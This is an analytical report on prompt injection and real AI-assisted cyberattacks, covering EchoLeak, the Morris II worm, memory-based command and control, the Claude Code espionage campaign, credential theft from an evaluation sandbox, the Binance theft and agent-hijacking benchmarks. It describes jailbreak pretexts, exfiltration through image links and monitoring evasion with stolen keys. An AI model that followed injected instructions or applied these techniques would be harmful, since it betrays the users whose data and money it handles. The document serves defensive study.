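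The US government has moved in this direction for ordinary software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for civilian federal agencies, once based its advice mainly on severity and recommended fixing critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days. It later began a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and noted in *BOD 22-01* that a CVSS base score does not account for such use.

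On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which bases deadlines on four factors: whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. Agencies must start meeting the deadlines by December 7, 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that certifies cloud services.

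These are seven of the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*:

| Known attacks | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
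| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that gives attackers only partial control if the system is exposed, someone is known to have exploited the flaw and attackers can automate the attack. If none of those three conditions holds, the agency can wait until the next upgrade to fix a flaw that gives total control. Ranking the two flaws by the damage they could do would put the less urgent one first.

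### Would the deadlines work for an agent?

The directive covers flaws with CVE numbers, so it wouldn't apply to most prompt injections. A company could still ask the same questions about its own agents, but some of the answers would be unclear.

An attacker can automate the attack on the agent with payment rights by sending the same invoice to thousands of companies. CERT/CC counts control as total if the attacker can trigger every action that the vulnerable component can perform, so an injection that can make the agent use any of its tools gives total control. Nobody is known to have attacked this agent. Given these three facts, the deadline is three days if the agent is publicly exposed and 60 days if it isn't.

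CERT/CC calls a system exposed if untrusted people can access it over a public network. It is safer to rate the payment agent as exposed, because it reads whatever strangers send and the attack requires only that one of them send an invoice. A security team might well rate it as not exposed, since no outsider can log in to it.

Unreliable attacks cause a similar problem. CERT/CC classes a flaw as giving only partial control if the attacker has just a small random chance of total control. An injection that works one time in fifty could fit that description, even though the attacker can keep trying, as Freysa's players could.

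Lawyers at Wiley Rein raise more practical objections to the directive. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), they call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and note that the directive doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch, or with attacks that begin before CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. Both gaps are more serious for agents. A developer can block one hostile invoice and leave the model just as likely to follow the next, and an attack on a company's private agent may never appear in a public catalogue.

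FedRAMP's rules for cloud services offer a better model for such cases. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. They may reduce the risk without fully repairing the flaw, by making it impossible to reach from the internet or to exploit automatically. For the payment agent, the company could require a person to confirm any change of bank account by calling the supplier on a number already on file. The hidden text could still fool the model as easily as before, but it could no longer redirect the money by itself.

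## The stages of an attack through an AI agent

A phone call to the supplier would stop the fraudulent payment at the last step, after the agent had read and obeyed the hidden text. The company might also have stopped the attack earlier. Brodt and colleagues divide such attacks into seven stages so that defenders can look for places to stop them. They adapted the stages from the Cyber Kill Chain, a model of ordinary computer attacks that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011.

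| Stage | Attacker's position before | Attacker's position after | What it depends on | Optional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial access | Can type or plant instructions somewhere | The model is reading the instructions | An application that takes in text, images or sound from outsiders | No |
| 2. Privilege escalation | The model may refuse | The model is willing to act | A weakness in the model's training or the product's restrictions | Yes |
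| 3. Reconnaissance | Knows little about the product | Can use what the model finds out about its files, tools and connections | A model that can work this out for itself | Yes |
| 4. Persistence | Influences one exchange | Influences later ones too | Memory or stored files that the model reads again | Yes, but stage 5 requires it |
| 5. Command and control | Has to rely on fixed instructions | Can send new ones | Persistence, and a product that fetches text from the internet | Yes |
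| 6. Lateral movement | Controls one assistant | Reaches other programs, devices or people | Permissions or shared data that connect them | Yes |
| 7. Action on objective | Has a model that obeys | Has the data, the money or control of a computer | The product's tools and permissions | No |

An attack can consist of only the first and last stages. In three of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues reviewed, the attacker got instructions to a model in text or an image, and the model followed them.

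### What happens at each stage

Privilege escalation normally means moving from an ordinary user account to an administrator's. A language model has no such accounts, so Brodt and colleagues use the term for getting past the model's refusals. They include familiar jailbreaking techniques in this stage, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, giving it a character to play or disguising the request.

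They also include tricks that target the product around the model. Some products limit which tools a model can use right after it reads content from an outsider. The hostile calendar invitation that led to a secret video stream got around this kind of limit. Its hidden text instructed Google's assistant to wait until the user typed an ordinary word such as "thanks" before opening the video call.

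Most hackers study a system before they break in. In an attack through an agent, this reconnaissance comes after entry, and the model does it for the attacker. Attackers seldom need it because they can plan the whole attack in advance for a particular product, and only one of the 36 attacks included it. It would help someone who plants instructions on a web page without knowing which assistant will read them. More capable models should make reconnaissance easier, since it depends entirely on how well the model can reason about its surroundings.

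An attacker's instructions can persist in an email or document, but they take effect only if the assistant retrieves that item again, which becomes less likely as newer messages arrive. Instructions in the assistant's long-term memory are much worse, because the product adds them to every conversation.

In October 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, used ChatGPT's memory to demonstrate command and control. A hostile web page made ChatGPT save a standing instruction to look up new orders on a page the attacker could edit. From then on, the attacker could change what ChatGPT did without repeating the original attack. Brodt and colleagues found only one other attack that reached this stage through the model itself, against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026.

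Lateral movement can spread an attack from one victim to many. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a worm, Morris II, that spread through email assistants. The first email made the victim's assistant copy the hidden instructions, along with private information, into new messages it drafted. When the victim sent one, it could infect the recipient's assistant. Lateral movement can also happen within one device. The calendar attack moved from Google's assistant to the Zoom app because the assistant had permission to open other programs.

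What an attacker can achieve depends on what the product can do. Brodt and colleagues consider the worst outcome to be an agent running the attacker's code, because the attacker can then install ordinary malware and no longer needs the model. They give little weight to attacks that only extract forbidden information, arguing that people could generally find it elsewhere. That was a fair view of the chatbots of 2023, but it is harder to defend for models that can break into a hardened test network by themselves.

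### Willison's three conditions for data theft

The seven stages describe what an attacker does, but a company choosing a product needs to know whether an attack could work on that product. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quicker test for one kind of harm, data theft. An attacker can easily trick an agent into handing over data if the agent has all three features of the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted input, access to private data and a way to send data out.

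Each of these is a normal reason to use an agent. An assistant that reads email already has the first two, since anyone can write to the user and the mailbox is private. The third is easy to overlook because an image or link in an answer is enough, as its web address can contain the stolen text.

The three features can also come from different suppliers. A user might connect one tool that reads web pages, another that opens company files and a third that contacts outside services. Each supplier could reasonably regard its own tool as safe. Willison points out that once users combine tools like this, the suppliers can do nothing to protect them.

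Vendors who learn of an attack usually block the route by which data left, and researchers have kept finding other routes. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of notes, has several examples. Salesforce's agent could load images only from approved sites, but one approved domain had expired. Researchers bought it, for $5 according to Brodt and colleagues, and received customer data there. Anthropic restricted the sites its Claude Cowork agent could contact, but it had to allow Anthropic's own sites. The security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make the agent upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

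In July 2026 Ayush Paul found a similar vulnerability in the ordinary Claude chat product. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. Paul used a chain of these page links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following such links.

OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing requests. OpenAI acknowledges that prompt injection could still make an answer wrong. Willison approves of the design because it uses fixed rules that nobody can persuade a model to ignore.

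The three conditions are a good test for the risk of data theft, but they don't reliably identify other harms. Freysa, for example, had no secrets to steal. An agent that reads invoices and makes payments can lose money without access to any private data, and one that can delete files can do damage without being able to send data out. A company that removes only one of the three conditions could still have a dangerous agent.

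### EchoLeak from the email to the leak

In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot met all three conditions. It read mail from strangers, it could search the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and its answers could contain images. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the account of the team that found the flaw. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material like this and did not repeat the attack, so they explain it but do not independently confirm it.

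The attack went through five steps, and a control failed or was missing at each:

1. The email arrived. Microsoft's classifier was supposed to catch instructions aimed at Copilot, but the researchers had worded them as an ordinary request to the employee.
2. The employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Nothing kept a stranger's message apart from the company's own documents.
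3. Copilot followed the instructions and put sensitive information into a web address in its answer. A filter should have removed links to outside sites, but it didn't recognise the format of this one.
4. The address was for an image, so the employee's browser tried to load it without a click. The browser had a list of permitted sites, and the attacker's server was not on it. A Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch outside content on request.
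5. The Teams service contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data. Copilot can name the sources it has used, which might have alerted the employee, but the email had told it not to mention that message.

Aim's first version of the attack showed the employee a link that they had to click. A later one loaded an image through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Using the Teams service removed that requirement too, which made the attack zero-click. Under the bug bar that Microsoft now uses for AI flaws, removing the need for user action would have raised the rating from Important to Critical.

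Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, discovered in February 2024, in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link that the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim reported EchoLeak. The fix blocked one route for getting data out but left the other two conditions in place.

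According to Ravia, the data at risk was whatever was in Copilot's context at the time: the conversation so far, the files and messages it had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the company. The attacker could not have copied a whole mailbox at once. An employee who asked about the holiday policy would presumably have exposed much less than one who asked about a planned merger.

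The attack worked only if an employee asked Copilot something close enough to the email's subject for it to retrieve the email, so Ravia's further claim that the attack did not rely on any specific behaviour by the victim is slightly too strong. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes Aim's own video, in which the victim asks about a topic the email mentions. Aim made retrieval more likely by writing one long email that covered many common office topics. An attacker could therefore expect some employee to trigger the attack eventually, but couldn't choose when, or what data it would extract.

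Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs by April and finished them in May, and customers did not have to install anything. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, but Microsoft's public statement said only that it had no evidence of exploitation. CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after the announcement, according to the flaw's entry in a public database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

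The same entry gives EchoLeak two CVSS scores, 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both assessors found that an attacker needed no account and no help from the user, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Only Microsoft recorded that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some information. It is hard to say who was right, because Copilot, the mailbox and the browser could count as one system or as three.

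EPSS, which forecasts attacks, did worse with this flaw. In November 2026 its estimate of the chance of exploitation within 30 days was still about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of the flaws it scores, but Microsoft had fixed the only copy of the service eighteen months earlier. Such a forecast makes sense for software that some customers never update, but not for a service that its owner can fix for everyone at once.

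### Have the chains grown longer?

On the scheme of Brodt and colleagues, EchoLeak has four stages. Their review covers attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and they conclude that attacks have progressed from two or three stages to four or more as a matter of routine. Their counts are below, with averages calculated from them:

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average |
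|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a total of at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, but its introduction gives at least 15. The individual entries add up to 22, seven from 2024 and 15 from the last period, so the abstract's figure is one short and the introduction's matches the last period alone.

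Most of the growth occurred between 2023 and 2024, and the data include only three attacks from 2023. After that, the share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% to 71%. There would have been no rise if Brodt and colleagues had classified three of the later attacks differently.

Most of the 36 entries are researchers' demonstrations, and a few people produced many of them. Rehberger produced 12, and Nassi, one of the review's authors, helped create three of the nine attacks with five stages. Researchers have reason to build longer chains because another data theft by the usual method would attract little attention, while criminals have no reason to add a stage that earns them nothing. The review is good evidence of what attackers could do to real products, but it can't show that criminals' attacks are getting longer.

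Assistants also gained long-term memory, links to other applications and the ability to run code during those years. These features made new attack steps possible, such as poisoning an assistant's memory. Attack chains may have grown longer more because of these product changes than because attackers became more skilled.

A longer chain doesn't necessarily do more harm, either. In one of the three-stage attacks, a web page made Anthropic's computer-using agent download and run ordinary malware, which gave the attacker persistence and remote control of the machine. The review doesn't count persistence and remote control as stages because the model had no part in them. Morris II has five stages and ends in stolen email data and spam. Freysa has three, and it was the only one of these attacks that led to a transfer of money.

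The total also depends on how the stages are defined. An earlier version of the paper had only five, because it treated command and control as a form of persistence and left out reconnaissance. No attack in the review has all seven current stages, but six have all five original ones. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks injected text into its working parts, treats the stages as optional and in no fixed order, and warns against forcing an attack into a sequence.

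EchoLeak shows how generous the stage count can be. It is counted as four stages: the email arrived, Copilot automatically mixed it with other material, the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, and the attack stole data. The first three together mean that an email arrived and Copilot later read it. The researchers spent most of their effort defeating controls, but those controls don't appear as separate stages.

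### Chains without a jailbreak

Brodt and colleagues define privilege escalation as jailbreaking, and they fill in that column for 33 of their 36 entries. In many of the 33, what they list isn't clearly a jailbreak. Two entries list automatic retrieval, as in EchoLeak, and one lists a tool that ran automatically. Another lists a bypassed approval, in which a coding assistant ran a command without the user's permission. Twelve more are labeled only "control bypass", which could mean bypassing a model's refusal or some restriction in the software around it.

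*SoK* (2026), a later review of injection techniques, also separates these cases. It treats the two automatic-retrieval labels as describing how the text reached the model, not as ways of overcoming the model's resistance.

This affects the trend as well. Without the four clearest cases in that column, the number of attacks with four or more stages falls from 22 to 18. Without the twelve vague cases too, it falls to 15, and the share would then have dropped slightly, from 50% in 2024 (six of 12 attacks) to 43% since (nine of 21). Some of the twelve probably did involve a refusal, so the true figures are likely to be somewhere in between.

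EchoLeak can still arguably be called privilege escalation. An outsider with no access to the company was able to use an employee's access, which is close to what the term means in ordinary computing. Reddy and Gujral use it in this sense. Ravia prefers "LLM scope violation", meaning that a message from outside the company got the model to draw on data from inside it.

Using one name for gaining someone's access and for overcoming a model's refusal is confusing, because the two problems need different fixes. Nothing suggests that Copilot refused anything in the EchoLeak attack, and the classifier, the link filter and the browser rule all operated outside the model. More training against harmful requests would probably have helped little. Training the model to disregard instructions in strangers' emails might have helped, and so would keeping those emails out of answers about internal projects.

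An attacker may succeed with requests that look ordinary. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) studies staged injections, in which an attacker fits the planted text to the work the agent is already doing. The agent takes at least two connected steps towards the attacker's goal, each of which can look harmless by itself, and still delivers the kind of result the user asked for.

One of the paper's settings is an online shop whose agent handles refunds. The agent has to act on what customers tell it, because a complaint is often the only evidence that a parcel arrived broken. The shop can't protect itself by blocking every action that depends on an outsider's text, since that would also stop refunds to honest customers.

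## Real attacks in which a model was one step

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers split the attack into tasks that each looked like routine technical work, as in the staged injections that *Blocking at the Boundary* studies. But here the attackers were the model's own users, and their targets took no part in the conversation.

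A model's part in a real attack is easy to exaggerate, because "AI hack" can mean anything from a well-written phishing email to a break-in carried out by an agent. Judging the model's importance requires knowing what it contributed, whether the attackers had to get past a refusal, and whether the attack would have failed without it. The last is usually a guess, since nobody can rerun the attack without the model.

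### Spying with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a few of these organisations. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and warned the affected organisations.

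A person began each attack by choosing a target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected login details, tested which systems they opened, and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. It also kept records so that another operator could take over. The hackers' program divided the work among several copies of Claude and tracked progress.

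People approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen logins, and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and analysing a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but it doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. Measured by time, people did between 1% and 14% of the work in the two examples. This greatly understates their role, because they picked the victims, built the program that ran the campaign and made every decision to go further. The estimate is good evidence that Claude carried out most of the individual operations, but weak evidence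 that the campaign could have run without people.

The hackers got past Claude's training by telling it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. This was a rather unspectacular jailbreak. Real security firms ask for the same tasks, and a useful model should help if the client has agreed to them. Claude had no reliable way to check for that agreement. Developers could train a model to refuse all such requests, but honest testers would then lose a tool they use to protect people.

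Splitting up the work made the pretext easier to sustain, since a request to check whether a password opens a server looks the same in an authorized security test and in a real attack. Anthropic eventually detected the hackers because they kept attacking for so long. A check applied to one request at a time would probably have missed much of the campaign, even if it worked well on the obviously harmful requests in a typical jailbreak test.

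Claude also made mistakes that hindered the hackers. Its output sometimes included login details that didn't work, or public information presented as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But an attacker can test a password in seconds, and the obstacle is probably smaller with newer models.

The campaign probably would not have failed altogether without Claude. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, open-source tools that human testers also use, and a state can employ people to run them. The hackers gained mostly speed and scale from the model. Without one, they would have needed more staff or more time, or would have had to attack fewer organisations at once.

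Outsiders have good reason to doubt parts of this account. Anthropic named no victims and gave no evidence for blaming China. It published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that would let other security teams search their own records for the same intruders. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude, so it had to infer what the hackers did elsewhere.

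The campaign embarrassed Anthropic, because Claude had helped spies for long enough to get them into several organisations. But the report also serves Anthropic's interests by presenting Claude as extremely capable and recommending that defenders use more AI. A company is unlikely to invent a story in which its own product helps a foreign government, so the central claim is fairly credible. The percentage and the claim that this was the first documented attack of its kind deserve more caution.

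### Criminals and stolen AI accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives readers more to check than Anthropic's earlier report did, because it lists technical traces for several groups. Microsoft had independently described one of the spying methods in July.

In those nine months, Anthropic found criminals and lone activists working much like the spies of 2025. The most serious criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One operator ran software that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.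 The same affiliate then copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

In another attack, the criminals started with one stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Defenders who reviewed alerts the next morning would have been too late to stop them. One attacker also claimed that two of the companies they had broken into and extorted had paid them bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000.

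Most of the affiliates' intrusions began with stolen or leaked login details. Anthropic describes what Claude did after that, but not how the affiliates got it to comply. They may have used false pretexts, as the spies did, or their requests may have looked too ordinary to trigger a refusal. If ordinary requests were enough, closer monitoring of accounts would have done more than stronger refusals.

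The affiliates also had a way around monitoring. They stole AI access keys from their victims and used them to run further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer. If Anthropic bans an attacker's account, the attacker can continue with someone else's key. Jailbreak tests don't measure this weakness because the tester already has access.

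ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale anyway, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals searched the internet for ways into networks long before they had AI. Without Claude, the affiliates would probably have continued more slowly and with fewer victims.

The model may have made more difference to a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the attack worked on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, some of which showed people's political opinions, from a platform for managing election campaigns. Anthropic argues that such attacks would have required many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible for one person with limited resources, but Anthropic can't know how much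 the activist could have done without Claude.

Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. Its separate study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a broader picture, though it covers only accounts that Anthropic caught. According to a summary by a law firm, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which 560 accounts (about 67%) did. The model's usual role was therefore closer to that of a hired programmer than to that of the agents in the spying campaign.

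### Instructions planted in an AI company's test system

In another case from the September report, a Russian-speaking criminal actor used a victim's own AI system against the victim, whereas the attackers described so far had used models to do their own work. Anthropic calls this actor GTG-50020. It had earlier broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

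The actor then attacked the AI industry's supply chain. In a supply-chain attack, a criminal breaks into a supplier to reach the companies or services connected to it. An AI vendor had an automated system that ran evaluations in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep whatever runs there from affecting anything else. The actor planted instructions in this system that made it output the credentials it held, including the keys the vendor used to access models from several AI providers.

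The actor used those keys to keep attacking the vendor and other targets at the vendor's expense. In a follow-on campaign, the actor tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these attacks succeeded. The actor wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen different attempts failed.

The injection was essential to the first theft because it made the system give up the keys. The actor may not have had to break a refusal, since an evaluation system exists to process submitted material, and Anthropic doesn't describe the planted text or any resistance to it. The vendor's more serious mistake was to keep working keys where the test system could reach them. If the sandbox had held only keys with a small spending limit and no access to anything else, the same injection would have gained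 the actor very little.

The vendor was not unusually careless. Anthropic saw several other actors use prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, software that connects an application to models from different companies. A business that resells or tests models needs keys to many models, so a successful injection against it can be worth much more than one against an ordinary office assistant.

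Unlike EchoLeak, this attack had a real victim. But outside specialists can't check the steps, because the only account comes from a company that doesn't name the vendor or say what kind of agent read the instructions.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, which North Korea denies. Binance published its first findings five days later, and The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, gives most of the dates:

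| Date | What the attackers did | Known part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, through a tampered developer tool | None in the infection itself |
| September | Infected a second engineer's computer with a coding test for a job that didn't exist | None |
| October 20 | Gained control of two wallet developers' systems from the second engineer's computer | The attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools |
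| October 29 | Used stolen login details to run a malicious script and move the money | None |

Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's login details. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who else worked on the wallets. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes how they used a recruitment platform to approach another engineer who was looking for a new job. The second engineer had several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, before receiving the coding test.

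The final script targeted the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. In the first four minutes, the attackers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets. They then took bitcoin and other currencies, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. By November 3, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance promised to repay its customers.

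Some of the coverage overstates AI's role. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the first engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool and clicked on a malicious advertisement. The engineer downloaded a fake version of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Someone looking for any other developer tool could have made the same mistake. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) treats this as blaming AI for the breach, but Zhao was talking about hacking in general and didn't identify any step in which AI helped the thieves.

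Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, takes almost the opposite view. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argues that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI. They otherwise relied on a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial reason to draw attention to fake interviews. But the dated steps support the argument, so it doesn't depend on trusting Segal.

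Segal is right about what was new, but that doesn't show how much the AI tool mattered. In September the attackers controlled an engineer's computer, but they still needed to reach the people who had access to the wallets. The tool helped them do that on October 20, so it was an important step in the attack as it happened. The published accounts don't explain what the tool did for the attackers, so we can't tell whether they could have succeeded without it. The tool might have held login details, run commands on colleagues' machines or only found out where to look.

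The attackers had spent four months on Binance and had recovered from losing their first foothold, so they would surely have looked for another route. They might have found one through the same over-broad permissions, or they might have had to take more risks and been caught. It is reasonable to call the tool a real step in the theft, but not to say that AI caused it.

There is also no public evidence that anyone jailbroke the tool. An internal assistant is supposed to help the engineer who is logged in, and the attackers were working from that engineer's computer. If the tool accepted their requests as the engineer's own, it would have had no reason to refuse them. In that case, Binance would have learned more by testing what a thief using an employee's computer could reach through the tool than by testing how well the tool resisted harmful prompts.

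The theft is also hard to rate on the severity scales. A jailbreak scale such as Anthropic's doesn't apply if there was no jailbreak. Microsoft's criteria fit better, because they include whether an attacker can act with another user's privileges, but they cover flaws in the product. A tool that worked as its owner intended might not count as flawed, even though it gave a thief with one employee's computer a path to two others.

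### Which attacks become public

In 2026 several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, acknowledged that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, with no criminal involved. Testers had turned off the safeguards to measure what the models could do, so nobody needed a jailbreak. The failure was that the tests were not properly isolated from the outside world, and even a model whose public version refused every harmful request could have caused the same incidents.

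Those incidents are known because the companies disclosed them, and most public evidence about criminals also comes from company disclosures. Anthropic can report the misuse it finds on its own service, but it can't see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. A developer that barely looks for misuse will have little to report. A list of public cases therefore makes the most watchful companies look as if they have the worst misuse.

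Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that was an illicit attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic credits the safeguards on those models, which may well be the main reason. GTG-50020's many failed attempts to reach an unreleased model suggest that criminals do want the best ones. But the result would be the same if attackers had used Fable and Mythos without being noticed, or had found that cheaper models were good enough.

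Thefts of money are probably overrepresented among the known cases, relative to quiet thefts of information, because they are harder to miss or conceal. Binance could hardly hide the loss of $6.3 billion, especially after suspending withdrawals. A company that loses documents through an office assistant may not notice, and if it does, it may tell only its lawyers.

Public cases also omit attacks that a refusal stopped, since these have no victim to describe. It is therefore impossible to tell from public cases how often an attack needs a jailbreak. If refusals stopped nine attempts in ten, most of the attacks that became public would be ones in which the model never refused, and refusals would look irrelevant even though they had stopped most attempts.

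Sometimes even the victim's security team doesn't hear about the first step. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake can't report it without admitting to having looked for another job, possibly on a company laptop. Segal doesn't claim that this happened at Binance. The suggested remedy is for employers to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, which costs almost nothing and could give defenders weeks of warning.

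## From one broken step to a completed attack: measurement and defence

Unlike public cases, tests also record failed attacks, and a careful tester can see where each one stopped. An attack steals data or money only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model follows it, the product allows the action, and the data or money gets out. Because all four steps must succeed, end-to-end success (achieving the attacker's final goal) can be far rarer than success at any one step.

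*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day hacking contest in September 2025 that gives a rough idea of the gap between breaking one step and completing an attack. In the contest, 217 active players attempted 11 challenges against AI systems. About 98% completed the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had several steps. Some players may have run out of time or interest, so the extra steps probably don't explain the whole difference.

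### Hijacked agents that didn't finish the job

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of success in the same test. They set up private copies of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker could only post what an ordinary user could post. The agent's real user asked for something simple, such as adding a thumbs-up, while the attacker planted text meant to make the agent do one of 21 other things, such as deleting a project or changing the account's email address. Each agent faced 84 attacks, because the test paired each of the attacker's 21 goals with two user requests and two ways of planting the text.

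A language model judged whether the agent had turned away from its user's task. A fixed rule then checked whether the attacker had got the intended result, for example whether an access key had reached the attacker's server. The counts here follow from the published rates:

| Model | Diverted from the user's task | Completed the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 of 84 (23%) | 1 of 84 (1%) |
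| GPT-4o-mini | 28 of 84 (33%) | 2 of 84 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 of 84 (51%) | 2 of 84 (2%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 of 84 (50%) | 3 of 84 (4%) |
| OpenAI o1 | 72 of 84 (86%) | 14 of 84 (17%) |

The first four agents had an added warning not to obey web pages, while o1 relied on its training to give web content the lowest priority. All five models are now outdated. Even at the time, one to three completed attacks were too few to rank the first four.

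Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it often took a first step for the attacker, then clicked on something irrelevant or went back to its user's task. They call this "security through incompetence". It protects users only until agents improve. The most capable agent, o1, completed about one in five of the attacks that diverted it, compared with one in 14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models that can break into a hardened network by themselves are unlikely to lack the skill to complete these attacks.

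A low end-to-end success rate can also hide failures that matter to the victim. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used AgentDojo, a test with simulated banking, travel, office and chat tools, which counts an attack as successful only if the agent does exactly what the attacker wanted. If the agent sends money to an account the attacker didn't specify, the attack counts as a failure even though the user loses the money. In the same study, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under its default instructions, but the agent had often only put off payments that lacked details. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act, so that they wouldn't mistake this hesitation for resistance.

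### Successes of unequal harm

An average over several attacks can also mislead when some would do much more damage than others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested five malicious goals on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also outdated now. The mildest goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The worst was to send the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

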